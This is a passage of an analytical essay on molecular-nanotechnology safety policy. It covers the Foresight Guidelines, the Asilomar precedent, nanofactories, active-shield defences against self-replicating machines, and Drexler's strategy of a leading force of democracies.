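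### Adoption and the recombinant-DNA precedent

The Monterey group hoped that sponsors of molecular nanotechnology research would endorse and adopt the Guidelines. In a history of the Guidelines written seven years later, Jacobstein mentioned presentations at Stanford University, a National Academy of Sciences workshop and an Aspen Institute seminar, and a reference to them at a US Senate roundtable, but he named no funder, laboratory or regulator that had adopted them. He wrote that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Freitas and Merkle supported an earlier version in their book, but they belonged to the same circle, and Merkle had helped to write that version.

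The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative was the most obvious funder to adopt safety rules for molecular manufacturing, but it had no reason to if it thought the technology was nonsense. By Drexler's account, its founders invited no speakers on the subject and spent nothing on it, partly because popular stories about ravenous "nanobots" had made it embarrassing.

In October 2004 the Foresight Institute published version 4 of the guidelines, in which Jacobstein had recast the rules as scorecards. Professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each item, for a maximum of 40, 40 and 55 points respectively. He hoped this would move the discussion from loose recommendations to self-assessment. But there was little to assess, because no company used self-replicating machines and any company could have given itself full marks for avoiding them.

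The drafters were encouraged by earlier rules that had worked. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Privately funded scientists voluntarily submitted their plans for review, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. The drafters thought this showed that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective".

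James Lewis, whose company maintained Foresight's website, later explained why the comparison does not hold in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (2009). He recounts that scientists had published methods for splicing DNA in 1972. Some of them feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might live in the human gut. Leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met for three days at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. They assigned the strictest containment to the experiments that looked most hazardous. Some precautions, such as using bacteria with such exacting needs that they could survive only in the laboratory, resembled Drexler's vitamins.

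The researchers who wrote these rules were already using recombinant DNA, and they could not resume their experiments until they settled the fairly narrow question of how much containment would make the work safe enough. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still "a visionary proposal", in Lewis's words, and he thought it was decades away. Nobody's work for the next ten years or so depended on rules about escaping replicators. Lewis expected no serious discussion of the technology's consequences until people agreed that it was at least very likely to arrive soon.

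Unlike Foresight, the NIH could also make its rules a condition of its grants. Lewis reports that in the 34 years after Asilomar, nobody documented a public health hazard from recombinant DNA, so regulators could loosen the restrictions with some confidence. The Foresight drafters had no experiments to learn from, so they could base each revision only on further argument.

Waiting for the technology to exist is also risky. Biologists took about three years after the first gene-splicing papers to agree on precautions, and the danger turned out to be small. Drexler feared that a breakthrough in assemblers would allow much less time. If he was right, the Asilomar method would start too late, but experience with the Guidelines suggests that nobody has a reason to adopt rules written decades early.

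### Factories that make factories

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a short paper called *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that no one needed to build free-living replicators to get the economic benefits of molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), explains that Drexler had based his 1981 article on biology, "hence the early focus on self-replication". His later designs looked more like ordinary factories.

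In a nanofactory, rows of fixed molecular tools build small blocks from chemicals that the operator supplies. Larger machines join these blocks into bigger ones, and still larger machines join those, until the product is finished. Merkle called this arrangement convergent assembly. If each stage joined eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, it would take only 20 stages to go from blocks 100 nanometres across to an object 10 centimetres across.

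In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) analysed the power supply, the joints between blocks and the damage from natural radiation for one such factory, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. Output could therefore still grow by doubling. If a 10-kilogram factory took three hours to copy itself, and each copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after 30 hours, weighing about 10 tonnes in total.

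Growth on this pattern is limited because somebody has to deliver 10 tonnes of the right chemicals, connect the power and supply the instructions. According to the Foresight press release, a machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that efficient manufacturing could avoid all risk of accidental runaway replication. They wanted to prohibit building "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine".

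The paper retracted less than the BBC suggested when it reported that the "nanotech guru" had turned his back on goo. Drexler and his co-authors had already written in 1991 that "the chief danger of nanotechnology isn't accidents, but abuse", and had described a factory that contained no self-copying machines. Lewis dates the recognition that accidental grey goo was a red herring to 1988. The main change was in the role of tiny replicators, which had been the basic means of production in 1986 and were now both unnecessary and forbidden.

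Drexler blamed the fear of grey goo on a misreading of *Engines of Creation*. He was partly right, because the book explains how to make replicators safe. But it also describes an accident as one way grey goo could begin, so readers' fear had some basis in the book.

The paper shows that manufacturers can avoid the accident, but not that they will. They seem to have good reason to when making ordinary goods, since the nanofactory should be both simpler and more efficient. Other jobs might tempt people to let replicators work outdoors. Lewis mentions clearing fields of rubble after a disaster and turning asteroids into space habitats, where a machine that feeds on its surroundings would be useful. The 1991 book's solution for most such jobs is to build machines in a factory, without the ability to copy themselves, and then spread them where people need them.

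This approach is harder to apply to defence. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that a defence against hostile replicators would eventually have to copy itself too, because there would be no other way to "get defenders everywhere they need to be in time". If so, even the safest factories would not remove the risk of an accident, because the self-copying defenders could cause one.

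### How the Guidelines changed

Jacobstein incorporated the 2004 paper into the Guidelines almost immediately. Version 4 tells manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines, but keeps the older restrictions for anyone who builds them anyway. By version 6, in April 2006, he was writing about "autonomous replicators", machines that carry the equipment and instructions for copying themselves. He thought manufacturing did not need them, but that replicators dependent on outside control might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security.

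| | Version 3.7 (June 2000) | Version 4 (October 2004) | Version 6 (April 2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Principles and design rules | Self-scored checklists | Self-scored checklists |
| Replicators | Must be unable to copy themselves in nature | None in manufacturing; any others must be unable to copy themselves in nature | No autonomous replicators in manufacturing; dependent ones acceptable for some special uses |
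| Response to misuse | Legal penalties and loss of access to technology | Also research on monitoring and defence | Also "immune" defences, possibly in place before an attack |
| Treaties | No specific proposal | No specific proposal, though treaties might cover particular weapons | The same, with more attention to verification |

Lewis compares the main rule of 2000, a flat prohibition, with its 2006 counterpart, under which manufacturing uses "inherently safe system designs requiring no autonomous replication". The 2000 rule was about how to restrain replicators that designers would presumably build. By 2006, the rule rested on the assumption that responsible designers would not build them, so the main concern was irresponsible designers.

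The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt examined version 4 in a lecture in July 2005. Rothblatt (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, reduced the rules to a flowchart. A technology that does not copy itself is acceptable if it is healthy for people and the environment and does not threaten national security. A technology that does copy itself is banned unless it stays in a controlled environment and its operators can audit what it has done. If it meets both conditions, it is acceptable in the hands of an ethical operator.

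She found several gaps. The drafters wanted penalties that exactly matched each kind of risk, but they wanted as little regulation as possible. In her experience as a lawyer, these aims conflict because spelling out every case makes the rules longer. The scorecards came with no advice on what to do with a score. Rothblatt supposed that an ethical operator would probably be one with perfect marks, but the operators mark themselves.

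She also noticed that the drafters were "overwhelmingly consumed" with self-replication even though they called it unnecessary. She estimated that nearly half the rules concerned it, and 12 of the 27 scorecard items do mention it. This emphasis makes some sense if those items are meant for people who ignore the advice to avoid replicators, though such people are the least likely to fill in a scorecard.

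Her most serious objection was to the complete ban on replicators in open environments, which she called "a huge hole". Replicators that could respond to a disaster might save many lives, and the Guidelines had no procedure for permitting them. She proposed a treaty organisation, IntelRep, with exclusive worldwide rights to develop self-replicating technology. Like the satellite organisation Intelsat, it would have countries as shareholders and sell its products to them. Three competing laboratories on different continents would develop the technology.

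IntelRep would put the most dangerous machines in a few visible places, which is an advantage over a code that anyone can ignore. Rothblatt also wanted it to make a profit so that its managers would have a reason to take risks, which is an odd incentive to give the only body licensed to release replicators. Four years later, Rothblatt (2009) instead proposed adapting parts of the Asilomar rules to self-replicating nanotechnology.

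### Misuse and arms races

All of these safeguards depend on the maker wanting to be careful. A malicious maker can build replicators that don't need the vitamin, put the blueprint on board and ignore the audit trail. Jacobstein accepted that a sophisticated group could, "with considerable difficulty", build replicators able to spread in nature. The group might use them as a nuisance, as a targeted weapon or, at worst, as a weapon of mass destruction. He therefore wanted monitoring and defensive machines as well as rules. He warned that an attacker might reprogram such defences to attack what they protect, much as the immune system attacks the body in an autoimmune disease.

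A nanofactory contains no dangerous replicators, but it is a versatile tool that could help an attacker. Unless somebody restricts what it can make, its products could include weapons or the parts of a replicator. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) called for central control of nanofactories for reasons like this.

States could use a nanofactory to make weapons. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons would be easier to build than free-living replicators and more likely to attract investment, so they moved the discussion of danger to military competition and arms control. *Unbounding the Future* had already warned that molecular manufacturing could take a weapon from working prototype to mass production in days. A country that fell slightly behind might then have almost no time to catch up, and its rivals would know it. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit called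 the prospect of such an arms race "terrifying". They hoped governments would avoid it through joint research programmes, in which each side could see what the other was doing, but they did not think this easy or likely.

They were less worried about terrorists. They observed that nerve gas is fairly simple to make, yet no terrorist had used it to destroy a city or even credibly threatened to. They did not expect terrorism with nanotechnology to be a primary concern while it remained harder than terrorism with nerve gas. Four years later, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The attack did not come close to destroying a city, but it showed that a private group would try.

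The argument that accidents can be prevented therefore answers only part of Drexler's original argument. It shows that a careful manufacturer is very unlikely to release grey goo, but not that others will fail to learn how to build replicators, or that a defence will be ready when they do. The 1991 book assumes that somebody, somewhere, will eventually escape regulation and arms control and make new weapons. It says the chief purpose of sealed labs and limited assemblers is "to buy time" for building machines that could protect against those weapons.

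## Active shields: how an automated defence was meant to work

Drexler wanted sealed labs and limited assemblers to protect the world during the defence lag, the period when people could build dangerous replicators but could not yet reliably stop them. The active shield would end that period.

### Why the defence would come later

Drexler based his explanation for the lag on biology. A bacterium only has to feed and divide, so it is far simpler than an immune system, which has to recognise many kinds of invader, including some it has never encountered, and leave the body's own cells alone. He expected the same to hold for machines.

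On the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, a critic of a later shield proposal compared the problem to missile defence. A global system to intercept nuclear missiles is much harder to build, technically and politically, than the missiles themselves.

The comparison with a bacterium makes the attacker's task look easier than it would be, though. A replicator able to consume the biosphere would be complex, and Freitas thought that such machines would appear only after "a lengthy period of purposeful focused effort". The lag starts when somebody can build a free-living replicator, which may be long after the first assembler, and defenders could use the years in between. The lag is therefore plausible, but nobody has a good way to estimate its length, and if defenders had enough of a head start, there might be no lag at all.

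### Patrols instead of walls

Drexler called the shield active to distinguish it from a fixed wall. He pointed out that in earlier wars, walls stopped invaders only when soldiers defended them. A wall stays the same while the attacker tries one tool after another. Even a perfect wall around a city would leave the forests and oceans outside undefended.

Members of the Extropians mailing list argued about how to defend against goo in a 1997 thread called *Re: Goo prophylaxis*. One insisted that a city's defences against goo would also have to withstand nuclear weapons, but thought the city might survive losing one layer of defence if it had several, including a diamond shell. In another message, a contributor thought a hard shell was the wrong idea and proposed a "friendly counter-plague" of defensive machines.

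Drexler's own design was closer to the counter-plague, and would fight bacteria and viruses as well as "dangerous replicators of all sorts". He also described a similar shield against missiles, which would sense a launch, assess whether it looked like a first strike, and act.

Assessing a threat is much harder with replicators than with missiles. A thousand missiles rising at once are easy to recognise, but a replicator might be the size of a bacterium, and by Freitas's figures a cubic metre of seawater contains about a trillion bacteria. The shield would also have to recognise permitted machines, such as medical devices, and spot hostile ones disguised as them. Freitas wanted a long-term research programme on these problems, including protocols for telling friend from foe. The Lifeboat Foundation's critic suggested that an attacker might also store the replicator's blueprint in DNA, which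 would make the replicator almost indistinguishable from a normal cell.

### An arms race in the laboratory

Drexler wanted engineers to develop the shield by running both sides of an arms race on a laboratory scale. One team would build a threat and another a defence. They would test the two against each other inside sealed labs, repair whatever weakness the test exposed, and start again with a better threat. The aim was to find the minimum requirements for a defence that reliably wins.

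Drexler expected the shield to be developed quickly because engineering would be automated. Earlier in *Engines of Creation*, he had argued that assembler-built computers could think roughly a million times as fast as people, so a year of their work would equal a million years of human engineering. He hoped to use this speed to give the shield "the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology". Replicating factories would build as much hardware from the designs as the defenders needed.

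Rehearsal is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it covers only the attacks that the designers think of. The laboratory is also a poor model of the place to be defended. Drexler's sealed workspace was no wider than a human hair, and a contest there would reveal little about finding replicators in an ocean. And since the labs let information out, the programme would accumulate a library of replicators that had each beaten some version of the shield, which would be among the most attractive targets in the building for a thief.

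### Whether the defenders could win

Drexler argued largely by analogy that a shield could work. Immune systems, police forces and armies protect complicated things against opponents who choose when and where to strike, and they often succeed. He saw no obvious advantage for the attackers.

This can be reconciled with the defence lag if the two claims apply at different times. The lag exists because an attack is simpler to design and so can come first. Once both sides have working machines, the defenders may have more of them, already in position, and may need only to break the attacker's machines. This advantage therefore helps only defenders who have already got through the lag.

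Drexler's argument also assumes a very lopsided contest. He spoke of giving the defence "overwhelming strength", and the million-year lead exists only over opponents who lack the same fast design systems. If two rivals both had them, each could spend its million years looking for holes in the other's shield. The argument therefore supports the feasibility of a shield much more strongly for a defender who is far ahead of everyone else than for one with near-equal rivals.

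Another weakness of the analogies is that immune systems fail constantly and police mostly arrive after the crime. A species survives immune failures because an infection that kills one body usually leaves others alive, but there is only one biosphere, and a single surviving replicator could start a new outbreak. Still, a shield would not need to prevent every loss. It would succeed if it could confine every outbreak to a field or a few streets.

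### Freitas's three advantages

Freitas argued that if both sides have equally good technology, the defenders should win while hostile replicators are still multiplying. Defenders can prepare by building large stocks of machines and placing them in advance. They can be more efficient, because their machines only have to attack, while the replicators have to copy themselves and hide or fight at the same time. They also have leverage, because breaking a complex machine usually takes less time, energy and skill than building one. Once the replicators stop copying and turn to destruction, only preparation remains fully effective.

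He expressed the balance between the two sides as a condition on their masses:

M<sub>defenders</sub> ≥ (t<sub>destroy</sub> / τ) × M<sub>attackers</sub>

As before, τ is the copying time, and t<sub>destroy</sub> is the time a defender takes to find and disable a replicator. If the machines on both sides weigh the same, the attackers gain mass at a rate of M<sub>attackers</sub>/τ and lose it at a rate of M<sub>defenders</sub>/t<sub>destroy</sub>. Their total mass stops growing when the second rate is at least as large as the first.

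If a replicator copies itself in 100 seconds and a defender needs one second to find and disable it, a tonne of defenders can hold 100 tonnes of replicators steady. If the defender needs 1,000 seconds, it takes ten tonnes of defenders to hold one tonne of replicators steady. Freitas assumed that t<sub>destroy</sub> would usually be much smaller than τ. This is plausible for the time spent disabling a replicator, but t<sub>destroy</sub> also includes the time spent finding it, which could be far longer.

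### A net for the air

The airborne replicators that could block out the sun were the hardest to defend against. Freitas proposed a net around the whole Earth. Its square holes would be 460 nanometres wide and its carbon fibres one nanometre thick, so the fibre's total volume would be only about 2,200 cubic metres. About 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> defensive machines, each one cubic micrometre in volume, would carry small pieces of the net.

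With their nets, these machines would weigh about 88,000 tonnes. Freitas imagined launching 88 kilograms of them from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. They would rise above the replicators, spread their nets, and descend at 10 centimetres a second on solar power. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. The machines would not copy themselves, so an error in them could not spread by replication.

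The total is surprisingly small, less than the weight of a large aircraft carrier. But if the replicators had already darkened the sky, each defender would have to bag roughly 50,000 of them, about 4,500 times its own volume. Freitas calculated that a slightly larger net could hold that many. However, he treated the replicators as dust and did not allow for any that cut the mesh.

Freitas's choice of hole size is also optimistic. He matched the holes to the smallest airborne replicator he thought could survive ultraviolet light long enough to copy itself once, although he had already calculated that a more robust machine could be only 350 nanometres across, small enough to slip through. A mesh fine enough to stop it would need only about a third more fibre, but the defenders would have to know about the smaller machine before they built the net.

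Animals would complicate the sweep. Freitas estimated that by the time the replicators were blocking 1 percent of the sunlight, about one insect in a thousand would have one in its breathing tubes, and an average bird would have about 40 in its lungs and air sacs. People would have about 10,000 each in their lungs. He proposed quarantining or inspecting insects and birds that passed through the net. There are at least 10<sup>18</sup> insects and, by his figures, 300 billion birds.

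### A monitor for every cell

To find replicators hidden in living things, Freitas proposed the microscopic monitors that Hal Finney found implausible. He estimated that the biosphere has 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> cells, excluding bacteria. Checking each one about once a year means checking 10<sup>19</sup> cells every second. If each check takes 100 seconds, that requires 10<sup>21</sup> monitors. Packed together, they would fill a cube ten metres on a side. At ten trillionths of a watt each, they would use about 10 gigawatts, which Freitas put at 0.1 percent of the power people generated.

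Monitors on this scale would give an early alarm. Suppose somebody releases one replicator into living tissue, it copies itself every 100 seconds, and each copy enters a different cell. A monitor would probably find one of them after about 20 minutes, when there would be some 300,000 replicators weighing less than a billionth of a gram in total.

But the monitors could not contain the outbreak alone. A machine that visits each cell once a year can contain only replicators that take about a year to copy themselves. Other defenders would have to arrive quickly, because an unchecked population would weigh 35 milligrams half an hour after the alarm and more than two tonnes an hour after it. The scheme also does not cover bacteria, which Freitas took to be about half of all living matter, or replicators that stay outside cells.

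Freitas made a similar calculation for one person. About 10<sup>11</sup> monitors, with a total volume of a tenth of a cubic centimetre, could check every cell in the body once a day. They would detect a milligram of hostile machines in about a thousandth of a second. He thought this would leave plenty of time to respond, because a milligram of machines drilling through tissue would need about 60 years to kill a person, and killing in one second would take about 40 grams.

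But drilling is an inefficient way to kill someone. The Lifeboat Foundation's critic expected small machines to rely more on information about the body's weak points than on energy. Injected botulinum toxin can kill an adult at roughly a ten-thousandth of a milligram, so a milligram of machines carrying a similar toxin would need less than 60 years to kill.

The critic also described an attack that would strain any monitoring system. The replicators would first multiply slowly, keeping as far apart as possible, until there was about one in every cubic metre of air and water. They would then multiply quickly everywhere at once and produce machines to attack the defences. At Freitas's minimum size, all the replicators in the first stage would together weigh about ten kilograms. The clean-room dust monitors of the 1990s, which Freitas hoped to improve on, could measure concentrations of about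 ten particles per cubic metre.

All these defences must wait for mature nanotechnology. Freitas called them feasible "using molecular nanotechnologies of comparable sophistication" to the attacker's. His calculations suggest that a civilisation that already had such machines would have a fair chance against most replicators. Of his recommendations, infrared satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for hot spots could start soonest, but it could only warn of an outbreak.

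### When the shield is the danger

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that a shield might be as bad as the threat it was meant to stop, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Later that year, responding to Freitas's calculations, he called such a defence "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

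Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes that remark and replies that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups, leaving no defence against hostile replicators. This is a serious reason to want a shield, but it does not answer Joy's point, because a shield could be unsafe even if going without one could be terrible.

Freitas and Merkle give a more useful reply by comparing the defence to the way cities deal with fire. A household extinguisher handles a kitchen fire, sprinklers and fire engines handle larger ones, and only a forest fire needs fleets of aircraft. A defence organised like this would keep its most destructive tools in storage most of the time, where an error would do less harm than in a shield that is always armed and present everywhere. It would also respond more slowly, which could be fatal against replicators that double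 every couple of minutes.

The strength of Joy's objection depends mainly on whether the defenders copy themselves. Freitas's nets might do a great deal of damage, but no more than 88,000 tonnes of small machines can do before they wear out. Self-copying defenders that misidentified their targets would have no such limit, and would in effect be grey goo. Freitas said that defenders should "ideally" not copy themselves. If Kurzweil was right that they would eventually have to, Joy's objection is very hard to answer.

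Adding more safeguards might not help much. A critic of the Lifeboat Foundation argued in a post that each extra control system makes the whole more complex and harder to predict. The critic also warned that one mistaken command could destroy the world, and that anything able to fight replicators would also serve as a weapon in a war between states.

#### Capture

An attacker might seize the shield, or its operators might misuse it. Drexler hoped to prevent both by building in limits. The Foresight Institute's definition of an active shield includes constraints "to limit or prevent its offensive use". Drexler again used missile defence as his model. A system in orbit that fires only at massive flights of missiles would be useless for a blockade. If it could not tell one side's missiles from the other's, it would protect both, and no general would command it from day to day. Other countries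 could inspect the designs and the construction to check what the system would and would not do.

It is hard to see how to carry this over to replicators. Everybody can agree on what a thousand missiles look like, but somebody has to decide which tiny machines are dangerous and keep revising the list as new ones appear. Operators who can update the shield to recognise a new threat can also update it to attack a rival's factories, but if they cannot update it, attackers will eventually design something it does not recognise. Inspection might catch a misuse in the original design, but it would have to continue for as long as the updates did.

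Later writers associated with Foresight have looked for ways to decentralise control. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, surveys decentralised approaches, beginning with James Madison's warning that a government must be able to control the governed and must also be obliged to control itself. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses the phrase "multipolar active shields" in a discussion that includes engineered viruses. Several shields would make it harder for one owner to dominate, but they would need a way to avoid treating one another as threats. Drexler and many of his critics disagreed about who should own the first shield.

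### The superswarm

The novelist John Robert Marlow rejected active shields as "seemingly suicidal" because he thought they would put weapons of mass destruction under the control of a non-human intelligence. In *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller *Nano*, Marlow (2004) proposed a defence with no central brain. Simple machines would fill the air, oceans and ground before any attack. Each would continually broadcast a signal that all was well. If the signals in an area weakened or stopped, the surrounding machines would multiply and attack from every side.

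An advantage of this arrangement is that attackers would set off the alarm if they silenced the sentries or jammed their signal. The swarm would also have no headquarters for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts could attack parts that had gone wrong.

By Drexler's definition, though, the superswarm is still an active shield. It has no central intelligence, but it must still tell friend from foe, a task Marlow would leave to machines deliberately designed not to be very clever. He thought false alarms would do little harm, since the swarm would take apart only hostile machines and some nonliving material. But it would need that material to copy itself, so an enemy could cause damage by repeatedly jamming the signal. And if two parts of the swarm each classified the other as faulty, the safety feature would cause them to fight each other.

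Marlow wrote that if the superswarm itself went wrong on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". He called the plan insane, though probably less insane than doing nothing. He also conceded that the superswarm could not exist before the threat did, so his scheme does no more than Drexler's to remove the defence lag. For the early years, he suggested putting the first nanotechnology laboratories in remote places, each with a large fusion bomb that would explode if anything escaped.

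### NanoShield

In 2006, Michael Vassar and Freitas turned the idea into the Lifeboat Foundation's NanoShield proposal, partly in response to Freitas's own analysis of runaway replicators. The foundation lists version 0.90.2.13 of the proposal among its current programmes. The proposal opens by conceding that biological weapons and new diseases are probably the more immediate danger.

The most detailed response came in about 2009 from the critic who wrote about missile defence and slow-spreading replicators, and who had translated the proposal into Russian. The translator wrote on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog that Vassar and Freitas hoped to make the shield reliable with many overlapping controls, and expected defenders to vastly outnumber attackers. The translator doubted they would, because far more people write computer viruses than run antivirus projects. A global shield would also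 have to cover every country, since replicators could multiply freely in any gap. The translator thought the world would have to unite politically to achieve this, which might happen only after a catastrophe.

In January 2008, the Lifeboat Foundation started a fund for the programme, with the much smaller goal of paying for a theoretical study by Freitas on a budget of $30,000. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), the foundation's spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde, who had helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines, said there would be no money in the near future for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms". Utility fog is a proposed cloud of tiny linked robots.

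In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas asked whether diamond-based replicators could copy themselves at ordinary temperatures. His calculations suggested that molecules can be positioned very reliably to build diamond at about 80 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, unwanted reactions might compete with several of the important steps. One wrong bond could ruin the part under construction, and a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or checks at every step. A machine of 70 million atoms would need an error rate below about one in 70 million to have a reasonable chance of completing a copy.

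If the effect is real, it could reverse the defence lag. A nanofactory could refrigerate the small space where it does the delicate chemistry and then assemble the parts at room temperature. The machines it made would work outdoors as long as they did not have to copy themselves, so defensive machines could patrol in warm air where diamond replicators could not reproduce. This would protect only against replicators that depend on this kind of chemistry. Bacteria use a different kind and copy themselves at room temperature.

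## Why Drexler wanted one group of countries to keep the lead

Someone would have to own a working shield, and contain dangerous replicators until the shield was ready. Drexler assigned both roles to the leading force, the first state or alliance to develop assemblers. He expected governments to control this force because assemblers would matter so much militarily, and he accepted that some force would take the lead "whether trustworthy or not". In *Engines of Creation*, he asked readers to imagine that they could set the leading force's policy.

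The leading force's first duty would be to keep all dangerous replicators out of a world with no defence against them. Drexler thought the force could easily contain its own machines, since simple replicators would lack the intelligence to plan an escape. He worried more about people, who might steal assemblers or develop their own.

### The strategies he rejected

Drexler reached his plan largely by elimination. He gave personal restraint only a few lines, because other researchers would do the work anyway.

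Drexler expected local bans to be popular and thought they would be disastrous. A protest movement can stop research only in countries where the public has power over the government, so if it fully succeeded, it would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because an invader cannot occupy territory or govern people with bombs, and resistance might still work. But an aggressor with nanotechnology or advanced AI could "seize and rule (or exterminate) even a nation of Gandhis". He feared that people would miss the difference because local campaigns often work against local dangers, such as a polluting factory.

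A verified worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he saw two obstacles. First, a treaty would struggle to define the work it forbids, because nanotechnology grows gradually out of ordinary biochemistry, whereas nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals. Second, inspectors would struggle to find microscopic replicators, whereas reactors and missiles are large enough that even imperfect inspection limits the size of a hidden arsenal. In the long run, he thought, nobody could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

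Suppressing the research by force would mean conquering and occupying countries with nuclear weapons. If the conqueror succeeded, the rest of the world would have to trust it to suppress its own research and to watch the whole planet forever. If its surveillance lapsed, a threat could develop in secret, and nobody would have been free to work on shields against it.

A secret crash programme by the democracies would probably leak, since it would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet leaders would suspect a decisive weapon, perhaps a programmable germ, and might attack while they still could.

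Drexler also doubted that a balance of power could last. During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. He wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler took joint development with the Soviet Union fairly seriously. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s, and he thought engineers on a shared project would find it easier to agree than diplomats negotiating the wording of a treaty. Verifying an arms agreement would in any case require inspecting laboratories so closely that it would amount to cooperation. But sharing the technology equally would leave both sides armed but unprotected, and would do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents. He concluded that any workable strategy had to include a shield.

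However, he applied his standards unevenly. He rejected a worldwide ban partly because it would fail in the long run, but he recommended other measures that he admitted could only buy time. A leaky treaty might buy time too. His reasons show that a ban could not replace a shield, but he never compared the delays from a treaty and from secrecy. He might have answered that a treaty slows down the countries that obey it, so the leading force could lose its lead. He did want activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular threats until defences were ready.

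### A comfortable lead

In 1986 Drexler thought the democracies together were already the leading force, with particular strengths in software and biotechnology. He wanted them to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a leader who feared losing might panic. They would use the lead to develop shields, while sealed labs and limited assemblers would give other people fewer reasons to develop the technology on their own.

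The democracies would also hide how they had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected engineers to use protein machines to build crude assemblers, which would make the protein machines obsolete. If the democracies divided up the work so that nobody knew more than a small part of it, they could then destroy the protein designs, which Drexler called burning the bridge from bulk to molecular technology. They would continue their research with the new assemblers, while everyone else would still have to find a way to build a first one.

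Rivals might reach the technology by a different route. Five years later, Drexler and his co-authors described how this could happen in *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*. In one scenario, a Japanese laboratory builds the first device for manipulating molecules and announces its results but keeps its methods quiet. Its success persuades even cautious funders elsewhere to pay for similar projects. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and an American project follows a year later, so the secrecy "scarcely delays" the spread of the technology.

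The scenario is hypothetical but plausible. Knowing that assemblers work might be enough to set off a race, and hiding even that fact would require the perfect secrecy Drexler had already ruled out.

Drexler wanted the institutions in charge to be as open as their mission allowed. He also wanted their goals to be very hard to change, so that rival countries could have some confidence in them. The democracies might build shields themselves, under foreign inspection, or build them jointly with other countries, sharing only the technology needed for cooperation and verification. He thought inspectors could learn what a system did without learning how to make one.

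Drexler hoped to find a role for the Soviet Union, and thought that inviting it to take part would offer some reassurance even if Soviet leaders refused. But he did not consider their consent necessary. As long as the democracies were strong and did not threaten any government's control over its own territory, he expected their opponents to see no advantage in attacking.

Someone would also have to judge whether a proposed shield was safe. Drexler distrusted expert committees that met in secret and favoured a public procedure proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, which journalists called a science court. Each side would list the facts it thought most important and cross-examine the other. A referee would look for statements that both accepted, and a technical panel would write opinions on what remained in dispute, without recommending a policy. A thorough public hearing might expose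 errors that a closed committee would miss, but it could also show attackers where a shield was weak.

### Keeping others from catching up

Drexler's plan contains a serious tension. He rejected conquest, and he thought that only totalitarian policing of the whole world could indefinitely stop others from developing assemblers. Such policing by a modern government, he wrote, would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". But he also expected the leading force to gain a temporary and overwhelming military advantage. He thought it would probably use that advantage to ensure "that no opponents are allowed to catch up" if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. He did not say how it would do so without conquest or policing.

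Drexler worded this as a prediction and may not have meant it as advice, but his argument that a shield could work depends on it. If the leading force holds its rivals back, the shield only has to withstand attacks backed by "whatever resources can be gathered in secret within the protected territory". Otherwise, attackers might have the resources of half a continent or, eventually, half the solar system. He admitted that the outcome of such a contest would be hard to predict.

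Timing resolves part of the contradiction. Drexler rejected conquest as a way to stop research before the breakthrough, when it would mean fighting nuclear powers on roughly equal terms. After the breakthrough, the leading force might be able to disarm them at much less risk. But his other objections would still apply. Nobody could restrain a power that had just disarmed everyone else, and that power would still have to watch every laboratory in the world.

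Drexler may have thought of the shield as a safer kind of police, since it would look only for dangerous replicators and could have limits built into it. But to find every dangerous replicator, it would have to operate inside countries that had not agreed to it. That is hard to reconcile with his promise to leave every government in control of its own territory.

A shield might not need a dominant owner to stop accidents and small groups, which would have few resources behind them. Most governments would also have good reason to let in a defence that protected their own people. The shield would be much less likely to work against a rival state. By Freitas's rule, defenders that are too slow to find replicators must outweigh them. A state outside the shield could build up a huge stock of replicators before releasing any, and could perhaps match the defenders' total mass. The shield's owner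 would therefore need either to be far stronger than rival states or to have an agreement with them.

An agreement looks more feasible than Drexler's process of elimination suggests. One of his two main objections to a ban was that inspectors could not find microscopic machines, but a working shield could find them. The dangerous period would be after the leading force had assemblers but before it had a shield. Its rivals would then have the same reason to attack as the Soviet leaders in his example of a secret programme. Drexler hoped that strength and a nonthreatening posture would deter them, but if falling one day behind could be fatal, rivals would fear a comfortable lead whatever the leader intended.

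### Gubrud's case against relying on strength

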